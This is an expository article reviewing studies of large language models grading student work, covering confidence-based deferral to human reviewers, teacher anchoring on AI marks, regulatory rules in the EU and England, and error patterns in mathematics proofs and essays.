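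The threshold also has to suit the model. Among the stated confidences and token probabilities, 86% were above 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.5 a person would check almost none of the grades. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend basing the threshold on the scores the model gives.

### Withholding grades when runs disagree

Deng and colleagues also used agreement as a signal, running Qwen 2.5-72B ten times on each short science answer. They raised the agreement required for an automatic grade from 55% to 95%, so all ten runs had to agree.

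| Possible labels | Agreement required | Share automated | Right among automated grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | 95% | 54.0% | 64.1% |

Under both labelling schemes, nearly half of the extra grades that the stricter rule withheld were wrong, so people checking them would have found many errors. Even so, with two labels, all ten runs agreed on the wrong grade for about 16 of every 100 answers. With five labels, the system left almost half of the answers to people and still graded more than a third of the rest incorrectly.

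### Using disagreement between models

Since one model can repeat an error in every run, a second model may be a better source of warnings. *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026) tests this idea with a method called SURE. The data came from 46 students in a programming course for psychologists, who answered 130 coding exercises and open questions in five assignments. Each answer earned 0 to 1 point in quarter-point steps.

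GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b, all small models that newer ones have replaced, each graded every answer 20 times. The researchers took each model's most common score as its grade and measured certainty by the share of runs that gave that score. They also combined the three models' scores into an ensemble.

They used the first assignment to choose a threshold. For each set-up they tried, they picked the one with the highest F1, a measure that balances errors found against unnecessary checks:

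```
F1 = 2 × errors found /
     (2 × errors found + unnecessary checks + errors missed)
```

In the example with 1,000 grades, checking 200 finds 60 errors, misses 40 and includes 140 unnecessary checks, so F1 is 120/300, or 0.40. Checking 500 lowers F1 to 0.28, because F1 gives unnecessary checks and missed errors equal weight. Equal weight may suit weekly homework, but in a final exam a missed error matters much more than a minute of a teacher's time.

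The typical best threshold was 70%, and the researchers applied it to the other four assignments. They simulated the human review of deferred grades using scores they already had. Four of the researchers had marked the answers independently, though one marked only two of the assignments. Whenever the certainty fell below 70%, a program replaced the model's score with that of a randomly chosen human marker. The most common human score counted as correct, and if there was a tie, any of the tied scores did.

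With this simulated review, the ensemble gave the correct score an estimated 93% of the time, compared with 91% to 95% for the individual people. The single models reached only 78% to 89%, because many of their wrong scores had a certainty above the threshold.

Review made the most difference for a few students. When the ensemble graded by majority vote alone, it gave one student an assignment grade 3.2 points out of ten below the lowest grade from the human markers. With review, no grade was more than 0.4 points outside the human markers' range. The ensemble saved between 26% and 58% of the human marking time, depending on the assignment. The single models often saved more, but only because they deferred fewer of their errors to a person.

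The researchers then repeated the test with GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral, a model for writing code. Each model graded every answer seven times. Newer models have replaced these three too. The table shows how many of the 46 course grades fell within the range of the human markers' grades.

| Method | Grades within the human range | Largest gap from the range | Human time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
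| GPT-5, one run | 34 | 0.5 | 100% |
| GPT-5, majority vote | 36 | 0.6 | 100% |
| GPT-5, with review | 40 | 0.5 | 93% |
| Three models, majority vote | 11 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Three models, with review | 44 | 0.3 | about 40% |

The two weaker models made the majority vote much worse, but their disagreements with GPT-5 exposed errors that GPT-5 repeated with confidence. However, people had to do about 60% of the original marking, and this brought only four more students into the range than GPT-5 with review did.

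The simulation favours any method that sends a lot of work to people, because the same people supplied the replacement scores and defined the correct ones. If they had reviewed everything, every course grade would have been close to the human range because of how the simulation was set up. Sending a random 60% of the marking to people would show how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right answers to check.

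Attempts to create useful disagreement within one model mostly failed. Shuffling the rubric's criteria and telling the models to be strict or lenient didn't make the grades more accurate, and translating the prompts into other languages made them less accurate. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4.1 nano's output helped, but only when the researchers combined its runs.

A teacher without a marked sample can avoid choosing a threshold. One option the researchers suggest is to check a fixed share of the answers, starting with the least certain. This controls the amount of work but not the number of errors that remain.

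### Whether reviewers correct the errors they see

SURE's simulated reviewers marked each answer without seeing the model's grade, but a real reviewer often sees a proposed grade and decides whether to change it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well 1,339 teachers in Greece do this. The teachers saw a student exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10.

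The proposed mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the work deserved 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI system, then asked them for their own mark. The table shows the average distance between the teachers' marks and the deserved mark.

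| Proposed mark | From a colleague | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Three points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Goulas and colleagues found that teachers corrected an unfairly low mark less when they believed it came from AI. The averages differ by 0.20 points, or 0.30 after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The adjusted effect is 22% of the gap that remained when the mark came from a colleague. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.10 to 0.50, so the effect is probably real but could be quite small.

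The label made no clear difference for the overly generous mark. That estimate is much less precise, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so the effect could still be as large as the one for harsh marks.

The error that remained under both labels is more worrying for deferral. The proposed mark was three points off, and teachers' final marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, even though they could work out the right mark by counting the correct answers. They removed roughly half of the error or less, so the assumption that reviewers correct half of the flagged errors may be realistic. But every teacher saw a proposed mark, so the experiment can't show how much better they would have done without one.

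Goulas and colleagues attribute the AI label's effect on harsh marks mainly to teachers' belief in the system's ability. This is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions and gave these ratings only after choosing a mark. The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. These group differences are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that familiarity with technology makes someone a better reviewer.

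Unlike reviewers in a deferral system, the teachers in the experiment had no warning that the mark might be wrong. A label such as "the grader was unsure about this answer" might make them check more carefully. But each teacher marked only one exercise, and a real reviewer may be tired after the first hundred. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, registered a further experiment on whether extra context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

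Hiding the model's grade until the reviewer has chosen one is a simple precaution supported by evidence from medicine. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, the opposite of the Greek teachers' mistake. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people learn to use the predictions better, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI.

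A teacher would therefore mark the deferred answer from scratch before looking at the model's grade and quoted evidence. The comparison may reveal something the teacher overlooked. Marking from scratch takes longer than approving a proposed grade, but the time savings reported for SURE already account for this, because its human markers worked without the models' scores.

### What regulators require

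The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. These rules do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes education, according to the law firm Heuking (2026). The SURE paper argues that sending uncertain grades to a person fits the Act's requirement for oversight.

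England has a stricter rule, under which Ofqual (2024) does not allow AI to be the sole marker of students' work in the qualifications it regulates. Ofqual's rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and it also cites the risk of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes the definition behind the rule, which describes an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

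Ofqual (2026) repeated the rule in a January working paper. It updated its policy in July and said in its notice that its regulatory approach had not changed. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces the notice.

If a system accepts 800 of 1,000 grades without human judgement, AI is the sole marker of those 800 answers, so this kind of deferral appears to break Ofqual's rule, however accurate the grades are. A person would have to judge every answer, as some university mathematics courses already require. But Ofqual sees a role for AI in checking the quality of human marking. An exam company could have people mark every script, run a model grader separately, and send the scripts with the largest disagreements to a second examiner.

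## Errors that remain in mathematics

Some university mathematics courses already combine several of these filters and have a person approve every grade. *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) describes two such courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Students took six ten-minute tests with two handwritten exercises each. Together the tests could add at most one point to an exam grade out of 20, so a wrong mark did little harm.

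### Five gradings and a human decision

GPT-5.1, since superseded, received the question, a worked solution, an image of each answer and a grading key that divided ten points among small steps. Its instructions were to give no credit without evidence in the student's work. It graded each answer five times, and the highest score became the provisional grade. An instructor then saw the answer, all five scores and the model's reasons, and accepted or changed the grade.

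Taking the highest score is the opposite of the veto. A student loses points over an invented error only if every run deducts for something, but keeps the points despite a real error if even one run misses it. With five independent runs of the careful grader from the earlier example, which catches 80% of flawed work in one run, this rule would fail almost no correct work but would catch only about a third of the flawed work (0.8⁵). Vanhoyweghen and colleagues chose it because they consider a mark that is too low more harmful than one that is too high.

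A program also flagged answers whose five scores varied widely. But no threshold reliably separated harmless variation from grading errors, so the instructors still had to look at every answer.

To measure the remaining disagreement, two people marked the same 30 answers to each of six questions, with and without the model's grades. The table shows QWK, calculated from the median of the model's five scores.

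| Question | Two people, without the model's grades | First person and model | Second person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 3, question 2A | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Test 3, question 2B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Test 4, question 1 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Test 4, question 2A | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Test 5, question 1 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Test 5, question 2A | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last two columns make the model look better than it is, because those people saw its grade before choosing their own. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues see signs that the model's grade acted as an anchor. The marks people gave without seeing it are a fairer test. For those marks, the median gap between a person and the model was one point out of ten, the same as between two people.

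The problem is therefore limited to a small share of answers. In about 3% of the comparisons, the model's grade was much further from a person's grade than the two people's grades ever were from each other. At that rate, a class of 200 students taking all six tests would have about 70 answers with badly wrong provisional grades.

The paper does not report what share of the provisional grades the instructors changed, so it is unclear how many of these errors they caught. The Greek teachers who saw a wrong proposed mark removed only about half of the error, so the instructors' check may not have caught everything either. Marking with the model's grades was 23% faster on average, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1% to 41%.

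According to the paper, people and the model disagreed on the question with a QWK of 0.50 because both people applied a grading step that the key did not mention. An early key for another question gave four of the ten points for "factoring correctly", and the model awarded them for any factorisation, even one that did not help solve the problem.

### Nearly 4,000 calculus answers

*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* covers a larger group, nearly 800 students who took short calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. The main model was GPT-4.1 mini, which is older and smaller than GPT-5.1. It transcribed each answer, then graded the transcription twice, once with a fixed rubric that gave points for specified steps and once with a flexible rubric that allowed more freedom in how a student reached the answer. The higher score counted. On some harder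 questions, o3-mini graded three times, and the run closest to the average counted. Newer models have replaced both GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini.

More than 20 reviewers, ranging from advanced high school students to graduate students, examined 3,851 of the model's evaluations and judged 79.8% correct, 9.6% acceptable and 10.7% incorrect. They also found 12.4% of the transcriptions problematic. These reviews are the closest equivalent to people overruling the model's grades, since the teaching assistants' marks remained the official grades and the model's scores were for reference only.

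On the 3,945 answers marked by assistants, the model's scores were on average 0.40 points lower than theirs. Combining the results for the ten quizzes gives an average gap of about 0.7 points, regardless of which score was higher, and about 80% of the model's scores were within one point of the assistants'. Many of the questions were worth only three to six points, so a gap of more than one point on about one in five answers is substantial.

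Over 90% of the model's scores were within one point of the reviewers' scores. But the reviewers were checking the model's output and used its rubric, so this comparison probably understates the model's error. The assistants used a coarser rubric designed for quick marking, so comparing the model's scores with theirs may overstate the error.

Two human reviewers using the same rubric gave identical scores to only about 45% of 171 answers to three hard questions. A model that gave the same score as one of them half the time would therefore be doing well on those questions.

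Some errors arose during transcription, before grading began. One student wrote 3 + 2 = 6 at the end of a limit problem. In one of three test runs, the transcription had 5 instead of 6, so a grader would not have seen the mistake. An instruction not to correct errors prevented this on that answer, and the researchers estimated that such corrections still occurred in under 2% of samples.

In another answer, the model clearly invented an error. The student had set u = cos²t and replaced sin²t with 1 − u. The model marked this step as invalid because sin²t = 1 − cos²t, but that identity makes the step valid. The researchers then told the model to avoid contradictions and to distinguish correct statements from incorrect reasoning, which made such cases less common.

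### A strict prompt and a lenient one

The prompt can also cause low scores. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* tested six model configurations on a discrete mathematics exam with seven open-ended questions and about 28 scripts. A strict prompt demanded explicit evidence and complete justification, while a lenient one gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or presentation. The table shows the average distance from the human marks, in points. Newer models have replaced all six.

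| Model | Per question, strict | Per question, lenient | Exam total, strict | Exam total, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50 | 2.01 | 12.5 | 8.2 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2.22 | 1.89 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 16.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49 | 2.11 | 18.4 | 13.8 |

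The lenient prompt reduced the average error for every model, but the errors remained large. The reported figures imply that the human totals spanned only about 30 points from the weakest script to the strongest. Giving every student the midpoint of that range would therefore be wrong by at most about 15 points for any student. With the strict prompt, three of the six models were wrong by about 16 points or more on average.

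The errors under the strict prompt were also systematic. For ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking, the average errors on the seven questions add up to 16.0 points (7 × 2.29), the same as its average error on the exam total. If it had been too harsh on some of a student's answers and too generous on others, the errors would have partly cancelled in the total, so nearly all the grading errors for each student must have gone in the same direction. The paper describes the strict prompt as too harsh.

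With the lenient prompt, some of the errors cancelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors on individual questions added up to 13.2 points, but its total was wrong by only 8.0. This does little to help a student who disputes the mark on one question, because that mark is still wrong.

The researchers wrote the lenient prompt after preliminary results showed that the strict one was too harsh, and then tested it on the same exam. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fitting the prompt to these scripts and these markers. The lenient prompt also did not help everywhere, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error on the last question rose from 2.61 to 2.93 points.

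Gemini 3.1 Pro with the strict prompt had the highest correlation with the human exam totals, 0.58. With the lenient prompt, its correlation fell to 0.34. The drop could be chance, since with 28 students the 95% confidence interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.26 to 0.78. For Claude Opus 4.7 and both versions of ChatGPT, the correlation changed by no more than 0.03. The lenient prompt may have mainly raised everyone's marks without making these models better at telling strong scripts from weak ones.

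The study did not measure how well human markers agreed on this exam, so some of the error may reflect one marker's habits. Those habits are unlikely to explain errors this large, because the two GCSE examiners agreed closely in mathematics.

### The last part of a proof problem

Mahinpei and colleagues compared human graders with one another and found that the gap between human and machine agreement varied greatly across the five connected parts of a single problem. Thirty students each wrote proofs for all five parts. Two copies of o3-mini graded every part using a rubric and the instructor's solution, and a third copy chose the better of the two grades. The table shows how often two graders chose the same level for the quality of the solution.

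| Part | Graduate and undergraduate assistant | Graduate assistant and model | Undergraduate assistant and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| B | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| E | 93% | 33% | 33% |
| All parts | 87% | 67% | 63% |

On parts C and D, the model agreed with the graduate assistant almost as often as the two assistants agreed with each other. On part E, the assistants agreed on 28 of the 30 submissions, while the model agreed with each of them on only 10. The assistants evidently shared a standard for part E that the model did not follow.

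Mahinpei and colleagues link the low figure to the way later parts depend on earlier ones. The model could see the earlier parts, so missing context is not the obvious explanation. But the study covers only one problem, and part E may differ from the others in more than position. Agreement also did not fall steadily. For the graduate assistant, it was slightly higher on part D than on part C.

The overall figure for a class also depends on how many students make mistakes. In an earlier trial with the same kind of prompt, o3-mini chose the human grader's level for 52% of the long proofs without mistakes and for 26% of those with mistakes. The samples were small and the confidence intervals overlap, but the pattern is plausible because only a flawed proof requires the grader to decide how much a mistake matters.

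### Good rankings from unreliable grades

Developers of AI systems often need only a model's average score over many proofs, which is easier to estimate than the score of each proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofAutoGrader, a grader built at Google DeepMind. It gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, a reference solution, specific marking guidelines and the proof, and asks for a score of 7, 6, 1 or 0. A proof worth 3 or 4 points therefore cannot get the right score.

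Experts and ProofAutoGrader both graded 840 proofs that 14 models had written for 60 olympiad-style problems. The models' average scores from the experts and from ProofAutoGrader had a correlation of 0.96 on the 30 easier problems and 0.93 on the 30 harder ones. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the harder problems was 0.87.

These correlations are weak evidence that any single grade is accurate, because averaging hides most of the random error. Suppose the grader is typically wrong by 2 points on a proof, with independent errors. The average over 30 proofs would then typically be wrong by only 2/√30, or about 0.4 points. On the harder problems, the experts' averages ranged from about 0.2 points for the weakest of the 14 models to 4.6 for the strongest, so an error of 0.4 would seldom put a weak model ahead of a strong one. A student's grade on a single proof would still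 typically be wrong by 2 points.

Luong and colleagues also tested single grades, but under harder conditions. Five models, all since replaced by newer ones, sorted 1,000 proofs into four categories (correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect) without a reference solution or marking guidelines. The categories were about equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The most accurate model, o3, was right 54% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 44%. When the categories were converted to points, the lowest average error was 18% of the scale, or about 1.3 points out of 7. At least 0.3 of those points came from the conversion itself.

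The 54% was measured without the usual aids, so it is not ProofAutoGrader's error rate. Experts do not always give the same grade either. They agreed exactly on 58% of the flawed USA Mathematical Olympiad solutions, though they were grading on a finer scale.

Final answers are much easier to check than proofs. With the correct answer in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 8 of 525 correct answers and passed 1 of 275 incorrect ones. But a correct answer can come from a bad proof. One problem asked for every strictly increasing function that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. A model tried only linear functions, found g(x) = 5x and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but a marker would give the proof few or no points because it never rules out nonlinear functions.

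ProofAutoGrader sometimes accepts invalid reasoning. In one proof, a model inferred b ≥ c from a ≥ b and a ≥ c. The same reasoning would give 2 ≥ 4 from 5 ≥ 2 and 5 ≥ 4. The grader missed the error, which was easy to overlook among longer expressions. According to Luong and colleagues, the grader tends to give scores that are too high.

### Seven graders and ten fields

*QEDBENCH* applies a similar test to university mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten fields, and 48 specialists scored them from 0 to 1. Where possible, two specialists judged the proofs for each problem, and a third settled disagreements. Seven models then graded the more than 1,300 proofs with rubrics that the specialists had refined. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. Newer models have since replaced all seven graders.

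The table gives the results for three of the graders. The paper reports how often each grader passed a flawed proof, and the catch rate is 100% minus that figure. The false-fail rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other figures.

| Grader | Share of all proofs passed | False-fail rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 67.7% | | |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | about 9% | 62% |
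| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 12% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | about 2% | 25% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the specialists', but it misjudged about a fifth of the proofs. It passed flawed proofs amounting to about 13% of the whole set and failed sound proofs amounting to about 8%. The pass rate is a poor measure of accuracy because these two kinds of error largely cancelled out.

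The graders also had to return a score before writing a justification, which may have made them less accurate than a grader that works through the proof first. But according to the researchers, graders that wrote an analysis often identified substantial flaws and still gave a passing or overly generous score, so scoring first cannot fully explain the errors.

The direction of the error varied by field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's and Grok 4's scores were too low by 0.14 and 0.15. The paper suggests that the models mark down complex analysis proofs without a full derivation, while specialists accept unstated steps in standard arguments, and that the models give credit to combinatorics proofs that only look rigorous.

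A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that the fields differ in how many proofs are sound. The models that wrote the proofs did very well in complex analysis and much worse in combinatorics. A grader's mistakes will be mostly false fails when nearly all the proofs are sound, and mostly missed errors when many are flawed. If a grader had GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates in every field, it would pass about 88% of the proofs in a field where 95% were sound, and look harsh. In a field where 45% were sound, it would pass about 62% and look lenient.

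The appearance of a proof had a small effect on some graders. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher scores to proofs dense with mathematical notation, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no clear effect.

Changing the rubric made little difference to how closely GPT-5.2 Pro's scores matched the specialists'. The specialists used a rubric that allowed standard graduate-level theorems. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with theirs when it used the same kind of rubric, and 0.67 when its rubric penalised advanced theorems that a student had not derived. The paper concludes that the model's own standards override the instructions. This goes further than the evidence, because both rubrics divided the scale in much the same way and many proofs may have used none of the penalised theorems. On the discrete mathematics exam, where the lenient prompt changed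 how much credit partial work deserved, the scores changed a great deal.

### Skipped steps and carried-forward errors

Several of these studies trace disagreements to steps the student left out. Mahinpei and colleagues found that o3-mini chose a lower level when a student skipped steps, even where the course allowed skipping them. For the algebra question, this would be like deducting a point because a student went from 11 − 2x = 3x − 4 to x = 3 without writing 15 = 5x.

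Models also make the opposite mistake. In the Brussels courses, GPT-5.1 sometimes gave full marks to an incomplete solution because it contained an expression that resembled the final answer. The researchers told it not to infer reasoning from a correct answer, except for trivial simplifications. The model must still decide what is trivial, which differs between a first course in algebra and a graduate seminar. A general request to be stricter or more lenient is likely to fix one of these mistakes and make the other worse. A rubric that lists the steps a student may omit addresses both.

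When an error carries forward, a grader has to decide how much of the later work is still valid. In the algebra rubric, a student who writes −6 and continues correctly to x = 3/5 loses only one point. In a proof, everything after the mistake may be worthless, as in the olympiad solution that applied a theorem to the wrong graph. The specialists' general rubric in *QEDBENCH* reduces the score to 0.75 for an isolated slip, to 0.5 for a mistake that affects other parts, and to 0.25 for a large early mistake that invalidates the rest. To apply such a rule, a grader has to find the mistake and work out which later steps depend on it.

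A mistake that the student abandons should not affect the score. In one of the Irvine quizzes, a student began to integrate s ln s with an unhelpful choice of parts, left the attempt on the page and then solved the problem correctly. GPT-4.1 mini gave 2 points out of 3 because of the first attempt. After the researchers told it not to penalise false starts that the student later corrected, it gave 3.

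### Unexpected methods and the size of the deduction

The reviewers of the calculus quizzes found two main kinds of grading error apart from misread handwriting. The model penalised valid methods that the rubric did not list, and it was too lenient toward explanations that followed the familiar steps but contained wrong reasoning. Both errors would occur if the model compared the work with the expected solution instead of checking whether each step was correct.

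Using two rubrics reduced the first problem. One student found the sum of a series correctly but wrote an unclear line and did not simplify the result. The model gave 2 points out of 3 under the fixed rubric and 3 under the flexible one, the same mark the teaching assistant gave. Across four of the harder quizzes, taking the higher of the two scores brought the marks closer to the assistants' than using either rubric alone. But taking the higher score cannot correct marks that are too lenient, and because the model was harsher than the assistants on average, any rule that raised its scores had an advantage.

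Automatic graders are especially likely to misjudge a proof that uses an unexpected method and also contains a small flaw. ProofAutoGrader received a geometry proof that was completely different from the reference solution. The proof's main lemma was false as stated because it omitted the condition that a certain segment must have a fixed slope. With that condition added, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the argument worked. ProofAutoGrader was right to object to the lemma but deducted too much, treating the whole solution as wrong, while the human marker gave it 6 points out of 7.

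Sometimes the marks differ because one rubric penalises the same mistakes more severely than the other. One calculus question asked for the local maximum value of x/(x² + 9). A student made algebraic errors in the derivative, found one of the two critical points and never gave the maximum value. The teaching assistant gave 2 points and the model gave 5. The teaching assistant's rubric had a few broad levels, while the model's gave separate credit for each stage. The researchers consider both marks defensible, so counting the three-point gap as the model's error would be misleading.

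When rubric levels are far apart, misjudging the severity of a flaw changes the score more. In a sample rubric from the proof course, the levels for solution quality were worth 8, 6.5, 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. A grader that finds the right flaw but chooses the next level down deducts up to 2 extra points, and o3-mini often made this mistake.

The model's comments were more useful than its grades. Mahinpei and colleagues asked 13 other assistants to rank anonymous feedback on the same submissions. In the 81 rankings that included feedback from both human graders, the model's feedback came first 28 times, more often than either human's or the option of writing new feedback. The assistants valued its detail when a proof had major errors but found it too long when the proof was largely correct. In courses like this one, the model could list possible errors while a person decides how many points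 to deduct for each.

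## Errors that remain in other subjects

In the GCSE study by Fox and colleagues, every model received the same generic prompt for all 328 questions, so mathematics can be compared with other subjects under the same design. The table shows the QWK between the two examiners, and the average QWK between the best model and each examiner. The last column is a rough estimate for an error-free grader, again assuming that the examiners' errors are independent.

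| Subject | Two examiners | Best model | Error-free grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Language | 0.65 | 0.75 (GPT-5.5) | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | 0.84 | 0.86 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.91 |
| Biology, chemistry and physics | 0.69 | 0.74 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.82 |

Newer models have replaced all three. Agreement with the examiners was highest in mathematics, but the best model's lead over a second examiner was largest in English, at 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14) compared with 0.02 in mathematics. Examiners disagree more about English, so a model has more room to do better than either of them.

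Fox and colleagues used none of the filters from the earlier sections. Each model read an answer once, at its lowest reasoning setting, and gave no rationale. The study therefore can't show how often the models gave the right mark for the wrong reason, or whether filtering would have brought them closer to the last column.

The English result is the least certain, because it rests on 899 answers to only eight questions. Picking the best of many models also favours one that scored well by chance, although models of all sizes reached the examiners' level in English. The models differed more in severity, with GPT-5.5 close to neutral and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B the harshest. The answers came from Medly AI's own mock exams, which imitate official papers.

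### University essays

Results were much worse for undergraduate essays. For OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a British research project, 125 psychology students at three universities volunteered 761 essays they had submitted for real assessments. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, marked each essay out of 100.

The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model. The most detailed prompts included the full rubric, the usual distribution of marks and a warning against bunching marks in the middle. They used 153 of the essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

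| University | Essays | Same degree band as the human mark | Average difference, out of 100 | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

OpRaise's summary gives the range for degree bands as 35% to 65%, but the funder, ai@cam, gives 35% to 63%, which matches the table. The results may slightly overstate the models' performance because they include the 153 essays that the researchers used to choose the prompts.

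The share of essays placed in the right band makes moderate errors look severe. Most degree bands are ten points wide (an upper second runs from 60 to 69), so if marks are evenly spread within the bands, a grader that is always five points off will put half of the essays in the wrong band. The 53% at Nottingham is therefore about what an average difference of 5.2 points would produce. Still, an error of this size can matter to a student, since one who deserves 72 and receives 67 loses a First.

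OpRaise compared the models with one official mark per essay, so it can't show how often a second human marker would have chosen the same band. The table also isn't a ranking of universities, because their essays came from different kinds of assessment. According to Student Voice AI, a company that analyses student feedback, the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams, the Manchester Metropolitan ones from coursework and the Nottingham ones from both.

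A smaller study from Cardiff and Melbourne, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026), shows that a reasonable class average can hide large errors. The researchers selected 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, both since superseded, marked them on seven criteria, and the researchers combined those marks into an overall mark.

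The models graded the essays under four arrangements. In two, they had only the rubric and read the essays either separately or one after another in the same chat. In the other two, they also saw human marks, with or without the marker's feedback.

The average human mark was 66.1, and the models' averages ranged from 3.6 points lower to 7.3 higher. Their marks for individual essays ranged from 24 points too low to 21 too high, and their marks for organisation ranged from 37 too low to 40 too high.

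Averages were highest when the models marked all the essays in one chat with only the rubric. Kay and colleagues suspect that the models' standards drifted upwards from essay to essay, although they did not test this. Starting a new chat for each essay is an easy precaution. Showing the models human marks and feedback brought only modest, inconsistent gains.

### How much of the pull towards the middle is real

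Both studies found central tendency, the bunching of marks towards the middle of the scale. In OpRaise, every model on average gave several points less than the human mark to essays that humans marked at 75, and several points more to those marked at 50. Kay and colleagues found a more extreme pattern. In their statistical model, an essay with a human mark of 50 would receive about 66, and an essay with a human mark of 80 would receive about 67.

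Some of this pull would appear even if the grader were perfect, because human marks contain errors. Suppose the average essay deserves 62, and error accounts for half of the variance in human marks. Many of the essays that received 75 had a generous marker, so on average they deserve 68.5 (62 + 0.5 × 13). By the same reasoning, the essays that received 50 deserve 56 on average. A perfect grader would therefore appear to mark the highest-scoring essays too low and the lowest-scoring ones too high, and the standard deviation of its marks would be 71% of that of the human marks (√0.5).

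In OpRaise, the spread of the models' marks was between 47% and 82% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and university. Errors in the human marks could explain the higher figures but probably not the lowest. Kay and colleagues chose their essays by human mark to cover a wide range, which strengthens the effect of these errors because the essays at either end are more likely to have had an unusually harsh or generous marker.

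Better evidence of real central tendency comes from school essays. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 open-weight models scored 1,000 essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection on a scale from 1 to 6. Human raters of these essays agree with one another at a QWK of 0.745. At that level of agreement, a perfect grader would give an average of roughly 5.2 to essays that humans scored 6, and roughly 1.5 to essays that humans scored 1. The models' averages were 4.0 and 2.15, so disagreement among human raters explains less than half of the shift toward the middle of the scale, and the rest came from the models.

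Combining models doesn't help when they all score too close to the middle of the scale, an error called central tendency. The best single model, GLM-5.2, reached a QWK of 0.604, while taking the median of the three best models' scores gave 0.594. *MADRAG* (2026) tested models on essays that at least one human rater had given the lowest or highest possible score. Having models debate the score reduced central tendency only a little, while having them retrieve reference material first helped more.

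If a grader ranks essays well but uses too little of the scale, a program can stretch its scores. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-scored essays to set the point where each score begins, and also took essay length into account. Three models all gave one 610-word essay a 3. The program combined these scores with the essay's length and raised the result to 4, closer to the human score of 5. Across the remaining essays, the method reached a QWK of 0.758, about the same as human raters. With only 25 human-scored essays, it reached 0.716.

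Essay length alone, converted to scores in the same way as in this correction, reached 0.688, better than any of the 18 models without correction. Grading this way would reward pupils for padding their essays.

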